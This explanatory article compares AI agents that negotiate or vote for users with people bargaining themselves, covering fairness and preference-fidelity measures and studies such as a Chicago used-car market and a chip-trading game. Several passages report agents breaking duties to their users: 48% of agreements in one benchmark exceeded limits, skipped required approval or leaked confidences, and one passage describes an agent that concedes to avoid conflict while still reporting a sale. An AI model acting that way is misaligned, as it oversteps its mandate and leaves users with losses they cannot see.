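# How personal AI agents that negotiate or vote for users compare with humans on fairness and preference fidelity

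## What is compared, and how fairness and fidelity are measured

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user in dealings with other people or their agents. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The user is the agent's principal, the term economists and lawyers use for a person someone else acts for. Delegation means letting the agent decide and act without the user approving each step. A user who reads an agent's suggestion and then makes the offer personally has only taken advice.

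Researchers study whether AI agents that negotiate or vote for users reach results as fair as those people reach for themselves. They also study preference fidelity, which is how closely an agent's choices match those its user would make or, on reflection, endorse. One agent might be told the lowest price its user would take for a bicycle, then advertise it and negotiate the sale without consulting him again. Another might vote for a member of a housing cooperative when it chooses between a new roof and a lower monthly charge, based on her answers to questions about her finances and plans.

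### Playing a game and representing a person

Bargaining well in a game does not show that a language model can represent a person. In most such games, the experimenter writes the payoffs into the model's instructions, and the model does not have to find out what a user wants, stay within limits on its authority or keep anything secret.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, divides the designer's problem into eliciting the user's preferences and making sure the agent honours them. Neither problem arises when a model plays for itself. Elicitation can fail because the user can't state their preferences fully or consistently, or because the agent misreads them. The difficulty depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer cares about commute, schools, layout, noise and much else, so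 the buyer's agent has far more to get wrong.

Agents can fail users even when they know the users' preferences. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) gave 17 language models a simulated user with a mandate: a price the agent could accept alone, a band in which it had to ask first, and a limit it could never cross. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful, but 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the user, such as staying within the limit, asking first or keeping a confidence. The number of deals closed is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular deal served the user. In a check with a simple rule-based agent, adding one sentence that revealed the user's limit eliminated the entire negotiated gain. Liu programmed the other side to exploit any such leak, but today's models often fail to do so, so the loss would probably be smaller in practice.

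### Measures of fairness

Most measures of fairness in bargaining start from the reservation price, the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with no deal. If a seller would accept at least $40 and a buyer would pay at most $80, a price of $60 gives the seller a surplus of 60 − 40 = $20 and the buyer a surplus of 80 − 60 = $20. Joint surplus is the sum, here $40. It does not depend on the price, because a higher price gives the seller exactly what it takes from the buyer.

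Outcome fairness is how evenly a result divides the gains, measured from the parties' true values. Here each side gets half the gains. Treating an even split as fair is a convention that gives researchers a fixed baseline, though someone might reasonably hold that the poorer party should get more.

Economists call a result Pareto efficient when no one can gain without someone else losing. In the bicycle sale, every price from $40 to $80 is efficient, even $79, which leaves the buyer only $1 better off. Walking away is inefficient because both sides could have gained from a deal. An agent can therefore be good at reaching efficient results but bad at dividing the gains evenly, or the reverse.

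In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure efficiency when several people bargain over several goods. They divide a group's actual joint surplus by the maximum that a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve by redistributing the existing goods without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. Bargainers who keep their values private will rarely reach 100%. Two groups can also get the same score by bargaining differently, one through many small concessions and the other through a few hard bargains.

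Dispersion is how widely outcomes vary across people. Suppose a hundred identical bicycles, each worth $80 to its buyer, sell at $60 in one market, while in another half sell at $45 and half at $75. The average price and the joint surplus are the same in both, but in the second market a buyer gains either $35 or $5, depending on who haggled. Low dispersion does not guarantee fairness. If every bicycle sold at $75, dispersion would be zero, but every buyer would gain only $5.

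Perceived fairness is how fair the parties say a result is. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which agents traded the belongings of the AI company's employees, participants rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). An average near 4, the midpoint, could come from deals that were all even or from lopsided deals whose ratings cancel out.

A more basic reason to measure perceived fairness separately from outcome fairness is that negotiators outside the classroom rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, as Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu point out in *What do people value when they negotiate?*. They rely instead on intuition, which also reflects how the other party treated them and whether they saved face. The two measures can even move in opposite directions, since negotiators who aim higher tend to get more but be less satisfied with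 it. A user who did not take part in the negotiation has even less information to judge by. How people feel about a deal still matters in its own right, though, because it affects whether they will deal with the same person again.

### Measures of fidelity

The simplest tests of fidelity give the user and the agent the same choices. If both rank a list of options, researchers can calculate the share of pairs that they rank in the same order. Suppose the cooperative member prefers the roof to the lower charge, and the lower charge to a bicycle shed, while her agent puts the roof first, the shed second and the lower charge last. The agent matches her on two of the three pairs, or 67%, which is only about 17 percentage points above what guessing would achieve on average.

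For ballots, the usual measure is the share of users' votes that the agent matches, which also needs a baseline for comparison. If 80% of members support a proposal, an agent that votes yes for everyone matches 80% of votes without learning anything about individual members' preferences.

When answers are on a scale, a prediction can be close without being exact. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests digital twins, models each built from one person's answers or records to predict what that person would say or choose. It measures accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. If half of a group answers 3 and half answers 5, twins that all answer 4 also score 0.833, even though they miss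 the differences between people. The study therefore also reports correlation, which measures how closely the twins' answers vary with people's. This is the measure that matters for a personal agent, because the agent has to represent its own user rather than the average person.

A third kind of measure compares the group's final outcomes rather than individual choices. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that copying a person's behaviour is the wrong test of a representative. It is too strict because much of what people say, such as their phrasing, doesn't affect the decision, and too lenient because small departures in the first round of discussion can grow by the last. They instead compare what each participant can expect to gain from the final outcome when the real people take part and when representatives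 stand in for them. They make this comparison for every decision procedure under consideration and use the largest difference as the score, so a perfect representative scores zero.

The share of votes that agents cast correctly can be a poor guide to whether the result stays the same. In a vote of 51 to 49, two agents on the winning side that vote the wrong way reverse the decision, although 98% of votes match. In a vote of 70 to 30, ten errors in each direction leave the count unchanged, although 20 people's votes went to the side they opposed. Whether the second case counts as good representation depends on whether one cares about the decision or the voter, so researchers who report only one measure implicitly choose between the two.

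### How an error about the user becomes an unfair deal

In the earlier example, the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $80. Now the buyer uses an agent that wrongly believes the buyer would pay $100. The agent learns the seller's limit and, trying to be fair, settles on $70, halfway between $40 and $100.

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $60, true values | $20 | $20 |
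| Price of $70, as the agent believes | $30 | $30 |
| Price of $70, true values | $30 | $10 |

The agent calculates that each side gains $30, but the seller actually gets three quarters of the surplus. A fidelity error has made the deal unfair, yet anyone who audits the agent's own records will find an equal split.

Under this rule, each dollar of error in the buyer's limit moves the price by 50 cents, and the buyer's loss is the seller's gain. Joint surplus stays at $40, so a measure of efficiency would not detect the error. If the agent's figure exceeds $120, the price exceeds $80, and the buyer would have done better with no deal. If the agent instead puts its user's limit at $35, it will walk away, and each side loses $20.

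Counting correctly ranked pairs might also miss the error. The agent prefers a lower price to a higher one, as its user does, so it ranks every pair of prices correctly. It goes wrong only when it compares a price between $80 and $100 with no deal, so it would get a perfect score on a test that never includes "no deal" as an option.

### People do not always agree with themselves

All of these fidelity measures use the user's answer as the ground truth, but people contradict their own earlier answers, which limits how high the measured match can be.

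Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to allow for people's inconsistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They built agents of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and put 177 questions from a long-running social survey to both. When the people answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their original answers. The agents matched 68.85% of those original answers. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives the study's "normalised accuracy" of 0.85. The abstract of a revised version puts this figure at 83% for agents built from interviews alone, against 74% for agents given only a person's demographics. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of about 2,000 people and 500 questions, reports a similar 87%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the raw accuracy behind that 87% as 71.7%.

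An agent can have a normalised score above 1.0, because it can match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose a voter says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but an agent that always says yes will match any one answer 80% of the time. No agent can do better than 80% in this case, so a person's retest rate is a useful yardstick but not an upper limit.

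The ratio also varies with the task. In five economic games, where people divided or risked real money, the choices of Park and colleagues' agents had a correlation of 0.66 with their users' choices. The users' own choices had a correlation of 0.99 when they played again, so their inconsistency explains almost none of the gap. Bargaining looks more like these games than like a survey, which is a reason not to assume the 85% figure applies to an agent that bargains.

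People's answers to some questions are much less stable than their answers to others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. In some cases, a person may have no stable preference for an agent to match. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same short chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

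People's answers can also change because their preferences have changed. A person who has lost a job, for example, may sensibly want less risk than before. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) estimates that noise accounts for 60% to 80% of the variance in how American households' stated tolerance for financial risk changed between 2007 and 2009, and that real updating accounts for the rest. An agent should follow real updates and ignore noise, but it cannot tell them apart from the changed answer alone. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an agent should then follow the earlier answer, the later one or some blend. This is why the definition of fidelity has to include what a user would endorse on reflection, even though that is hard to measure.

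### Assigned preferences and people's own

Experimenters can avoid much of this by assigning the preferences. In the induced-values method, the experimenter promises a buyer $80 for a token if the buyer can get it, and the buyer keeps whatever is left after paying the seller. The buyer's reservation price is therefore $80. The method assumes that, other things equal, people always choose more money over less (Smith 1980, *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*).

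Smith also lists ways the method can fail. Thinking and haggling take effort, which people may weigh against a small payment. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and some care what the other players get, out of fairness or envy. Experimenters usually address this last problem by showing each player only his or her own payments. That is a drawback in a study of fairness, because players who cannot see each other's gains can neither aim for an even split nor tell whether they got one.

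Induced values, which the experimenter assigns to participants, let researchers calculate surplus exactly, so they suit questions about outcome fairness. But when the agent receives the user's values as a list of numbers, the experiment tests whether it honours those preferences but not whether it could have discovered them. Studies that use people's own belongings or political opinions can test both, but researchers then don't know the true reservation price and must rely on what users say beforehand or how they feel afterwards.

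### Three study designs

*Agentic Interactions* uses the most direct design, which compares people bargaining against people with agents bargaining against agents. If the goods and rules are the same, this design shows how prices, shares and dispersion change when everyone delegates. It does not show how a person fares against someone else's agent, which may be the more common situation while only some people use agents. A difference between the two markets also does not by itself show whether the model or the user's instructions caused it. Qian and colleagues' experiment has the same design, but its agents have no users, so it compares people with models and tests only indirectly how well agents represent users.

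Another design, used in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives people an agent they may use or ignore and compares them with people who have no agent. This measures the effect of offering an agent, including to people who are reluctant to use it. It is safer to analyse the results by access than by use, because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't. If an agent adds $3 for anyone who uses it and half of the people do, access adds $1.50 on average, and dividing by the share of users recovers the $3. That correction assumes that one person's agent doesn't affect anyone else's results. In a bargaining group it does, so estimates of the effect of delegation itself are less reliable than estimates of the effect of access.

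Many studies test only agents and have no human baseline (results from people doing the same task for themselves under the same rules). Examples are Liu's benchmark and *Project Deal*, whose participants rated the deals but did not negotiate. Such studies are cheap and can be very large, and a researcher can replay the same negotiation with one sentence changed or a weaker model on one side. They can show that one agent serves its user better than another, or that an agent broke its instructions, but not whether people would have done better or worse. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) finds mixed evidence on how closely negotiations between AI systems resemble those between people, and suggests using large runs of agents to map the possible outcomes and smaller human samples to correct the results.

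## The Chicago marketplace: people haggling themselves and through agents they instructed

*Agentic Interactions* (2025), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, compared two versions of the same used-car market to test whether AI agents would make deals more alike. In one version, people haggled themselves, and in the other, AI agents haggled by following instructions that people had written. The agents' deals varied at least as much as the people's did, even though agents that run on the same model share its bargaining skill and don't get tired or embarrassed. Most of the variation depended on who had written the instructions.

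### One car, two markets

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents, for sale in the Chicago area. Sellers who failed to reach a deal could trade it in for $18,000, and buyers who failed could pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between divided $4,000 of surplus, and a price of $20,000 divided it evenly.

In the agent market, each participant wrote two sets of instructions, one for an agent buying the car and one for an agent selling it. Each participant's bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000. A participant would earn $2 if their agents always split the gains evenly and $4 if their agents always took everything. A negotiation that ended without a deal counted as zero.

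Participants controlled only the wording of their agents' instructions. The researchers asked each participant for a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the details of the sale changed, and showed them good and bad examples. In a January 2026 talk on *Agentic Interactions*, Imas said a bad playbook only set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while a good one laid out a bargaining strategy and an overall goal. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their playbooks.

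eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, summarizes the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions for agents and 304 haggled for themselves. The researchers put every set of instructions into the same template, ran every agent on the same model and gave each negotiation up to 12 rounds. eLLMo has a commercial interest in the idea that instructions shape what an agent does, so readers have some reason to be cautious about its figures.

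In the human market, each person was either a buyer or a seller and bargained with one partner in real time. The two exchanged offers until one accepted or the rounds ran out, and each person's bonus also depended on their surplus.

The researchers used induced values in both markets, so everyone earned more by winning more surplus. Differences between deals should therefore come mostly from how people bargained or how they told their agents to bargain.

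### Fewer even splits

eLLMo puts the variance of the agents' deals 16.5% above that of the human deals. Variance is an average of squared differences, which makes the gap look larger than it is. In dollars, the typical distance from the average deal grew by only about 8%.

Even that could be chance. If each of the 304 people bargained once, the human market produced at most 152 deals, and a variance estimated from that many is typically off by about 12% or more. Imas, Lee and Misra also hedge in the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, writing that agents led to greater dispersion "if anything". The safer conclusion is that delegation did not make the deals much more uniform.

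The evidence that agents reached fewer even splits is stronger. About 35% of the human deals divided the surplus 50–50, against roughly 14% of the agents' deals. With 152 human deals, the first figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 21-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Imas's slides on *Agentic Interactions*, the agents' results still cluster at the even split, but they also cluster at zero. A zero can mean that the agents failed to agree, so neither user gained, or that one side gave up the whole surplus. Some deals were clearly that lopsided, since eLLMo reports that a meaningful share of the agents' deals left the seller with almost none of the surplus.

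People bargaining for themselves reached an even split more often than their agents did, and in that respect their outcomes were fairer by the usual measure. eLLMo attributes this to the social pressure people feel to be fair when they bargain with another person, whereas an agent follows a fairness norm only if its user writes one down. That is plausible, but the researchers also asked users for a strategy and paid them for surplus. Someone who would offer to meet another person in the middle might not write that in a document called a strategic playbook. An experiment that reminded half the users to say how fair they wanted to be could help tell these explanations apart.

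The setting also made fairness unusually easy for people. Both sides had the same information about the car and its price range, and the midpoint was a round number. People's lead over agents might shrink if both sides kept their limits private, as they do in most real sales.

### Separating the author from luck

A language model can produce different text each time it runs, so two agents with identical instructions can reach different prices. A single good deal is therefore weak evidence about the person who wrote the instructions. To address this, Imas, Lee and Misra paired each person's buyer agent with many other people's seller agents, and vice versa.

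Suppose seller agents win $2,000 of the $4,000 on average. Maria's seller agent averages $2,600 across all the buyers it meets, $600 more than the average seller agent. Tom's buyer agent concedes $300 more than the average buyer agent. When the two meet, the best guess for Maria's surplus is $2,000 + $600 + $300 = $2,900. If she actually gets $2,750, the missing $150 comes from chance or from something specific to that pairing.

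If it made no difference who wrote an agent's instructions, Maria's average would move towards $2,000 as her agent met more counterparts. Averaging over 300 negotiations shrinks random variation by a factor of about 17, so a lasting $600 advantage would have to come from her instructions.

In the real data, differences between the people who wrote the agents' instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. The other 27% or so came from chance and from particular pairings of agents.

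To find out what about the authors mattered, the researchers converted each playbook into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. The embeddings explained 63% of the variation, and the authors' measured characteristics explained about 17%. These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The agents received no information about their authors' age, gender or personality, so those traits could affect a deal only through what the authors wrote.

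There is no comparable human figure for the 73% because each person in the human market had only one partner, so nobody can separate a strong haggler from someone who met a weak one. Human deals may depend just as much on who is bargaining. The experiment shows that a great deal of the difference between people survives delegation, but it doesn't show whether delegation makes those differences matter more.

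Using better models made little difference to these results, but in his talk Imas expected the variation to fall once developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because such agents would follow a user's main aims and depend less on how the user phrased them. He also expected the variation to be much larger among users who want very different things. The experiment excluded such differences by design.

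### Gender, personality and skill with instructions

The researchers measured characteristics including demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and delay, behaviour in economic games and negotiation experience. Demographics, game behaviour and experience predicted the results best. All of the characteristics together explained only about 17% of the variation, so gender or any one personality trait must explain less. Together, the characteristics accounted for less than a quarter of the advantage or disadvantage that people passed on to their agents.

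Women who haggled for themselves did worse than men as sellers, but the seller agents that women instructed did better than those that men instructed. Imas, Lee and Misra's data suggest that the instructions caused the difference between the agents, because the instructions were the only link between an agent and the person who wrote them. It is unclear why women would write better selling instructions. Perhaps some people find it hard to hold out for a high price in front of another person but have no trouble telling an agent to do it.

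The gender gap that agents reversed may not be typical of human negotiation. PsyPost's *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* describes research in which women and men earned virtually the same amounts in anonymous negotiations by text. If that is the normal pattern when people bargain in writing, agents would be creating a gender gap rather than reversing one.

Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for skill at instructing an agent so that it pursues the user's objective. They find that fluency varies considerably and that individual characteristics predict it. It also seems to depend on the task, since participants instructed buyer agents more effectively than seller agents.

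eLLMo treats all of the variation that the measured traits leave unexplained, about 83%, as fluency. But about 27% of the variation isn't tied to the author, so fluency can explain at most 56%, and even that is too high. Some authors may have put in less effort, since a total victory earned them only $2 more than an even split. Others may have told their agents to be fair and accepted a smaller bonus.

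A person can also write clear instructions and still get a poor result. The researchers compare instructions to a contract, which can't cover every situation. This creates a risk with AI agents, whose own objectives users can't see, and the researchers call it "specification hazard." For example, a seller might write "get the best deal you can" and get an agent that settles quickly to avoid conflict. She could easily miss the problem, because the agent would still report a sale.

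### What delegation does to existing advantages

The Camry experiment suggests that personality and negotiation experience still matter when people bargain through agents, but the gender gap among sellers changed direction. It also suggests that skill at writing instructions is a new advantage, since it has no obvious use when people haggle for themselves.

The new advantage matters for fairness because, when two agents agree on a price, every extra dollar for the user with better instructions comes from the other user, who may see only the final price and never notice the loss.

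Evidence from outside negotiation also suggests that this kind of skill is unevenly spread. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) classifies users by how they behave in conversations with AI systems. More fluent users negotiate with the AI and refine its work, which less fluent users rarely do. The researchers forecast from this that less fluent users will have less success. But users in the Camry market couldn't correct their agents during a sale, so people who work well with an AI step by step might have been no better than others at writing a playbook in advance.

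The inequality could be temporary, because instructions are easy to copy. A timid seller could give her agent the instructions a bolder friend uses, and a company that sells negotiating agents could include good instructions by default. If everyone used equally good instructions, most of the 73% would disappear. Instructions may matter less in other settings, as they made little difference in Anthropic's Project Deal.

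However, an agent may repeat a mistake far more often than a person would. Most people haggle over a car once every several years. In that time, an agent with a weak strategy might handle hundreds of small purchases for its user, and losing a few dollars on each would add up.

### Is an agent faithful if it bargains as badly as its user?

Here, the choice a user would make can differ from the one they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a seller always drops her price at the first objection and regrets it afterwards. If her instructions lead an agent to do the same, the agent makes the choice she would make but not one she would endorse, because she wanted more money and dislikes her habit of conceding early.

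Now suppose another seller drops his price because he thinks it's wrong to take most of the gains from a stranger. His agent might make the same offers, and it would be faithful by both standards. An agent that held out for more, as if correcting a mistake, would be disobeying him.

It is hard to tell these two sellers apart in the Camry experiment. The researchers paid participants according to their surplus, which gave everyone the same official goal, and both agents fail by that goal. But the payment doesn't remove people's concern for the other side. The practice runs help a little, because participants could see what their instructions led to and change them. If they saw a concession and left it in, it is more likely that they accepted it, though they may not have known how to fix it.

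Different people took part in the two markets, so the experiment also doesn't directly test whether agents bargain like the people who instructed them. Researchers can compare women's agents with women who haggled for themselves, but not a woman with her own agent. The reversed gender gap is evidence that agents don't simply copy the people they represent. To measure resemblance, researchers would need the same people to bargain both ways and then say which result they preferred.

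If every agent bargained as well as the model could, whatever its user had written, weak hagglers would gain and deals would probably be more uniform, but generous users could no longer choose to be generous. A sensible compromise might be for the agent to ask before it starts, "Do you want the highest price, or would you rather split the difference?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and would distinguish the two sellers. The Camry agents worked only from what their users had thought to write.

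### A competition with 180,000 negotiations

The Camry experiment measures how much it matters who writes the instructions, but provides less evidence about which instructions work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) has far more data on that question. In its competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then carried out 180,098 negotiations with each other. The competition had no matched group of people negotiating for themselves.

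Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and got feedback from a preliminary round of negotiations over a used table. The final round had three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant, and an employment contract between a recruiter and a candidate. Entrants had to write instructions that would work in any role. Every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each scenario, and all agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

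The chair sale was about price alone, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The two contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other. If a tenant cares most about the moving date and a landlord about the length of the lease, each can give way on the other's main issue and both gain.

The researchers scored agents on four criteria:

- **Value claimed** was what an agent won for its own side. In price negotiations, this was the difference between the price and the agent's best alternative, with zero for no deal. In the contracts it was a number of points, up to 3,500, with 500 for no deal.
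- **Value created** was the two sides' combined points, which applied only to the contracts.
- **Subjective value** was how the other side felt about the negotiation, including its fairness, measured with a standard questionnaire.
- **Efficiency** was how few messages the agents needed.

To see which styles worked, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warm instructions told the agent to be friendly and empathetic and to understand the other side's needs, while dominant ones told it to be firm and press its own side's interests. The same instructions could score high on both.

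| | All negotiations | Only negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer instructions | More deals, more contract points, more value claimed on price | Fewer contract points |
| More dominant instructions | Fewer deals, but more value claimed on price | More contract points, more value claimed on price |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, even though they got worse terms when they did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm agent reaches agreement in 95% of its negotiations and averages 1,500 points per contract, while a cold agent reaches agreement in 80% and averages 1,600. If each failure counts as 500 points, the warm agent averages 0.95 × 1,500 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,450 points and the cold one 0.80 × 1,600 + 0.20 × 500 = 1,380. A user who looked only at signed contracts would choose the cold agent, despite its lower overall average.

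Dominance had a clearer benefit in price negotiations, where dominant agents claimed more even after counting the deals they lost. Their conversations also ran longer, perhaps because the agents were less willing to compromise. The researchers found no sign that warmth and dominance changed each other's effects, so a person instructing an agent could in principle gain from both.

Warm agents' counterparts also reported more satisfaction, but these counterparts were AI agents answering a questionnaire. In a validation study, Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.576 between such ratings and those of people. That is fairly strong for this kind of measure, but the agents' ratings account for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings, so a user might well be unhappy with a deal their agent rated highly.

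The competition had no human comparison group, so the nearest comparison is with separate research on people, which is mixed. *Personality engineering with AI agents*, a later article by Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, cites one study in which warmth hurt people's economic results in price negotiations and another in which showing positive emotion helped them close deals and win concessions. The competition's results on warmth fit the second study better. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that how an agent expresses a personality may depend on the model, so the pattern in GPT-4o-mini may not hold for the much stronger models now in use.

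The competition provides little evidence about preference fidelity. Entrants wrote instructions to win a contest, and the agents had no users whose preferences they needed to represent. The contest also rewarded agents for pleasing the other side, which a person selling a chair to a stranger might not care about. Some entrants tried to make the other agent disclose private information. The entrants also weren't typical users. About 31% reported considerable or extensive negotiation experience, and only 4% said they had never used AI. Zhu and colleagues observe that neither this study nor the Chicago one covers practical choices about how users work with an agent, such as how much control they keep once it starts.

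One competition entry is relevant to whether skill at instructing agents is bad for fairness. Its creator told the agent to work out its goals, the value of each issue, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted before each negotiation, and to keep this analysis hidden. The agent earned the most points of any in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and received the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition. In the Camry market, better instructions mostly moved money from one user to another. When there are several issues to trade, a user who writes good instructions can also make the other side better off, although two users who are equally bad at writing them may both lose out without knowing it.

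## The three-player chip game: human traders, AI traders and optional delegates

When negotiators value several things differently, a good trade can make both sides better off. Two experiments studied this kind of bargaining with a game in which three players trade coloured chips. The first compared groups of people with groups of AI traders. The second gave people an AI they could consult or let trade for them. Groups seemed to do better when they could delegate, but few participants liked delegating best.

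### How the game works

Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of a chip of any other colour varies by player, from $0.10 to $1.00. Players know only their own values, but they can see everyone's chips and all completed trades.

Each game has three rounds, and each player makes one proposal per round, for a total of nine turns. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two players accept or decline privately and at the same time, and if both accept, the software picks one at random to make the trade. Players can't talk, so they bargain only through their offers. At the end, the experimenters pay each player the increase in the value of their chips.

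Suppose a red chip is worth $0.80 to Ana and $0.30 to Ben, and a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.60 to Ben. If Ana trades Ben 4 blue chips for 4 red ones, she gains 4 × 0.80 − 4 × 0.20 = $2.40 and Ben gains 4 × 0.60 − 4 × 0.30 = $1.20. The table compares this trade with two others.

| Ana gives | Ana gets | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blue | 4 red | $2.40 | $1.20 | $3.60 |
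| 5 blue | 4 red | $2.20 | $1.80 | $4.00 |
| 10 blue | 10 red | $6.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |

In the first trade, Ana and Ben exchange equal numbers of chips, but Ana gains twice as much as Ben. If Ana adds one blue chip, their gains become more equal and the joint surplus rises, because that chip is worth 40 cents more to Ben than to Ana. Players can't see each other's values, so they may judge a trade by counting chips, which can mislead them about who gains more.

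In both experiments, a group's score is its joint surplus divided by the most surplus a fully informed planner could create. If that maximum were $9, a group that made only the 4-for-4 trade would score 3.60/9 = 0.40.

### People and language models reach similar totals

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States to play in groups of three, with chips in two, three or four colours. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of AI traders, using the same chips and values. Some groups ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024. Others consisted of Bayesian agents, programs the researchers wrote for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of possible values for each opponent and rules some out as it sees which trades the opponents accept. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

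| Share of best achievable surplus | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The differences between people and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. With three or four colours, people clearly beat Gemini 1.5 Pro and clearly lost to the Bayesian agents. With two colours, neither gap was statistically clear.

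People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through very different trades. In the three-colour game, the median accepted trade between people swapped equal numbers of chips. In its median trade, GPT-4o gave away 1.6 chips for each one it received. A successful proposal earned a person $1.21 on average but GPT-4o only $0.44. The total counts both sides' gains, so a trade that earns its proposer little can still add a lot if the player who accepts it gains more.

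GPT-4o's generous offers usually succeeded, at least with other copies of GPT-4o. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and earned $3.17 per successful proposal, but the other players often refused their offers. GPT-4o was generous even though its instructions were to make as much money as possible. Qian and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid friction because its training rewarded cooperative conversation, though they can't confirm this.

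GPT-4o agents were quick to trade early and often missed better trades later as a result. In one example from the study, a player values blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10. On the first turn, the player accepts 9 blue chips for 9 red ones and gains 9 × 0.20 = $1.80. On the next turn, someone offers 10 blue chips for 10 red ones, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. People also missed gains, sometimes by declining profitable offers they had the chips to accept.

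### Why equal totals can hide different conduct

A group's total does not show how its members would do against a different kind of trader. Suppose every trade creates $2. A person proposes trades that give each side $1, while a conceding agent proposes trades that give itself $0.40 and the other side $1.60. In a group of only people or only agents, if each player proposes one trade and accepts one, everyone ends up with $2.

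If a group has one conceding agent and two people, the agent gets $0.40 from its own proposal and $1 from the one it accepts, or $1.40 in all. The person who accepts the agent's offer gets $2.60, and the other person gets $2. The group's total is still $6, but a user represented by that agent would have done better by playing in person.

Qian and colleagues tested each kind of trader only against its own kind, so they didn't measure the size of this loss. Their result shows that matching people's total surplus is weak evidence that a model can stand in for a person. A hard bargainer might easily exploit the same model, and users who discovered this could make harsher offers whenever they expected to face such a model.

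### An Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate

The AI traders in the first study had no users. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues let people decide how much of the trading to hand over. Their 243 participants played the four-colour game in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of help in each:

- **The Advisor** suggested a move, which the user could send, change or ignore.
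- **The Coach** waited for the user to draft a move and then commented on it, leaving the final choice to the user.
- **The Delegate** made the move itself and showed the user its reasons, but the user could not intervene.

On each turn, a player could delegate the proposal to the AI or write it by hand. The other players didn't know whether an AI had helped with an offer.

All three forms of help ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with almost the same instructions. Qian and colleagues had tried this model, but it mostly offered one chip for one chip, which earned very little. Zhu and colleagues told it to avoid such conservative trades and gave it examples of larger ones. In simulated games between three agents with these instructions, groups scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for people playing without AI. The agents' bolder style therefore probably came largely from the instructions.

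### How much the Delegate added

Groups with access to the Delegate scored about 0.621, which is 0.084 above the human baseline of 0.537. Groups with access to the Coach scored 0.026 above the baseline and those with the Advisor 0.006 above it, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for the Delegate is suggestive but not strong. If access to it had no effect, a difference of at least 0.084 in either direction would arise by chance about 3.3% of the time (p = 0.033). But the researchers tested three forms of help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. To correct for this, they multiplied the smallest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Before correction, the plausible range for the effect runs from less than 0.01 to about 0.16. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries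 Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite the result as better outcomes with the Delegate and don't mention this uncertainty.

Another weakness is that the human baseline comes from Qian and colleagues' earlier study, which used the same platform, pay and rules but had different players and ran at a different time. Zhu and colleagues describe the baseline as 216 people, although its average matches the average for the four-colour games, which only 72 of those people played.

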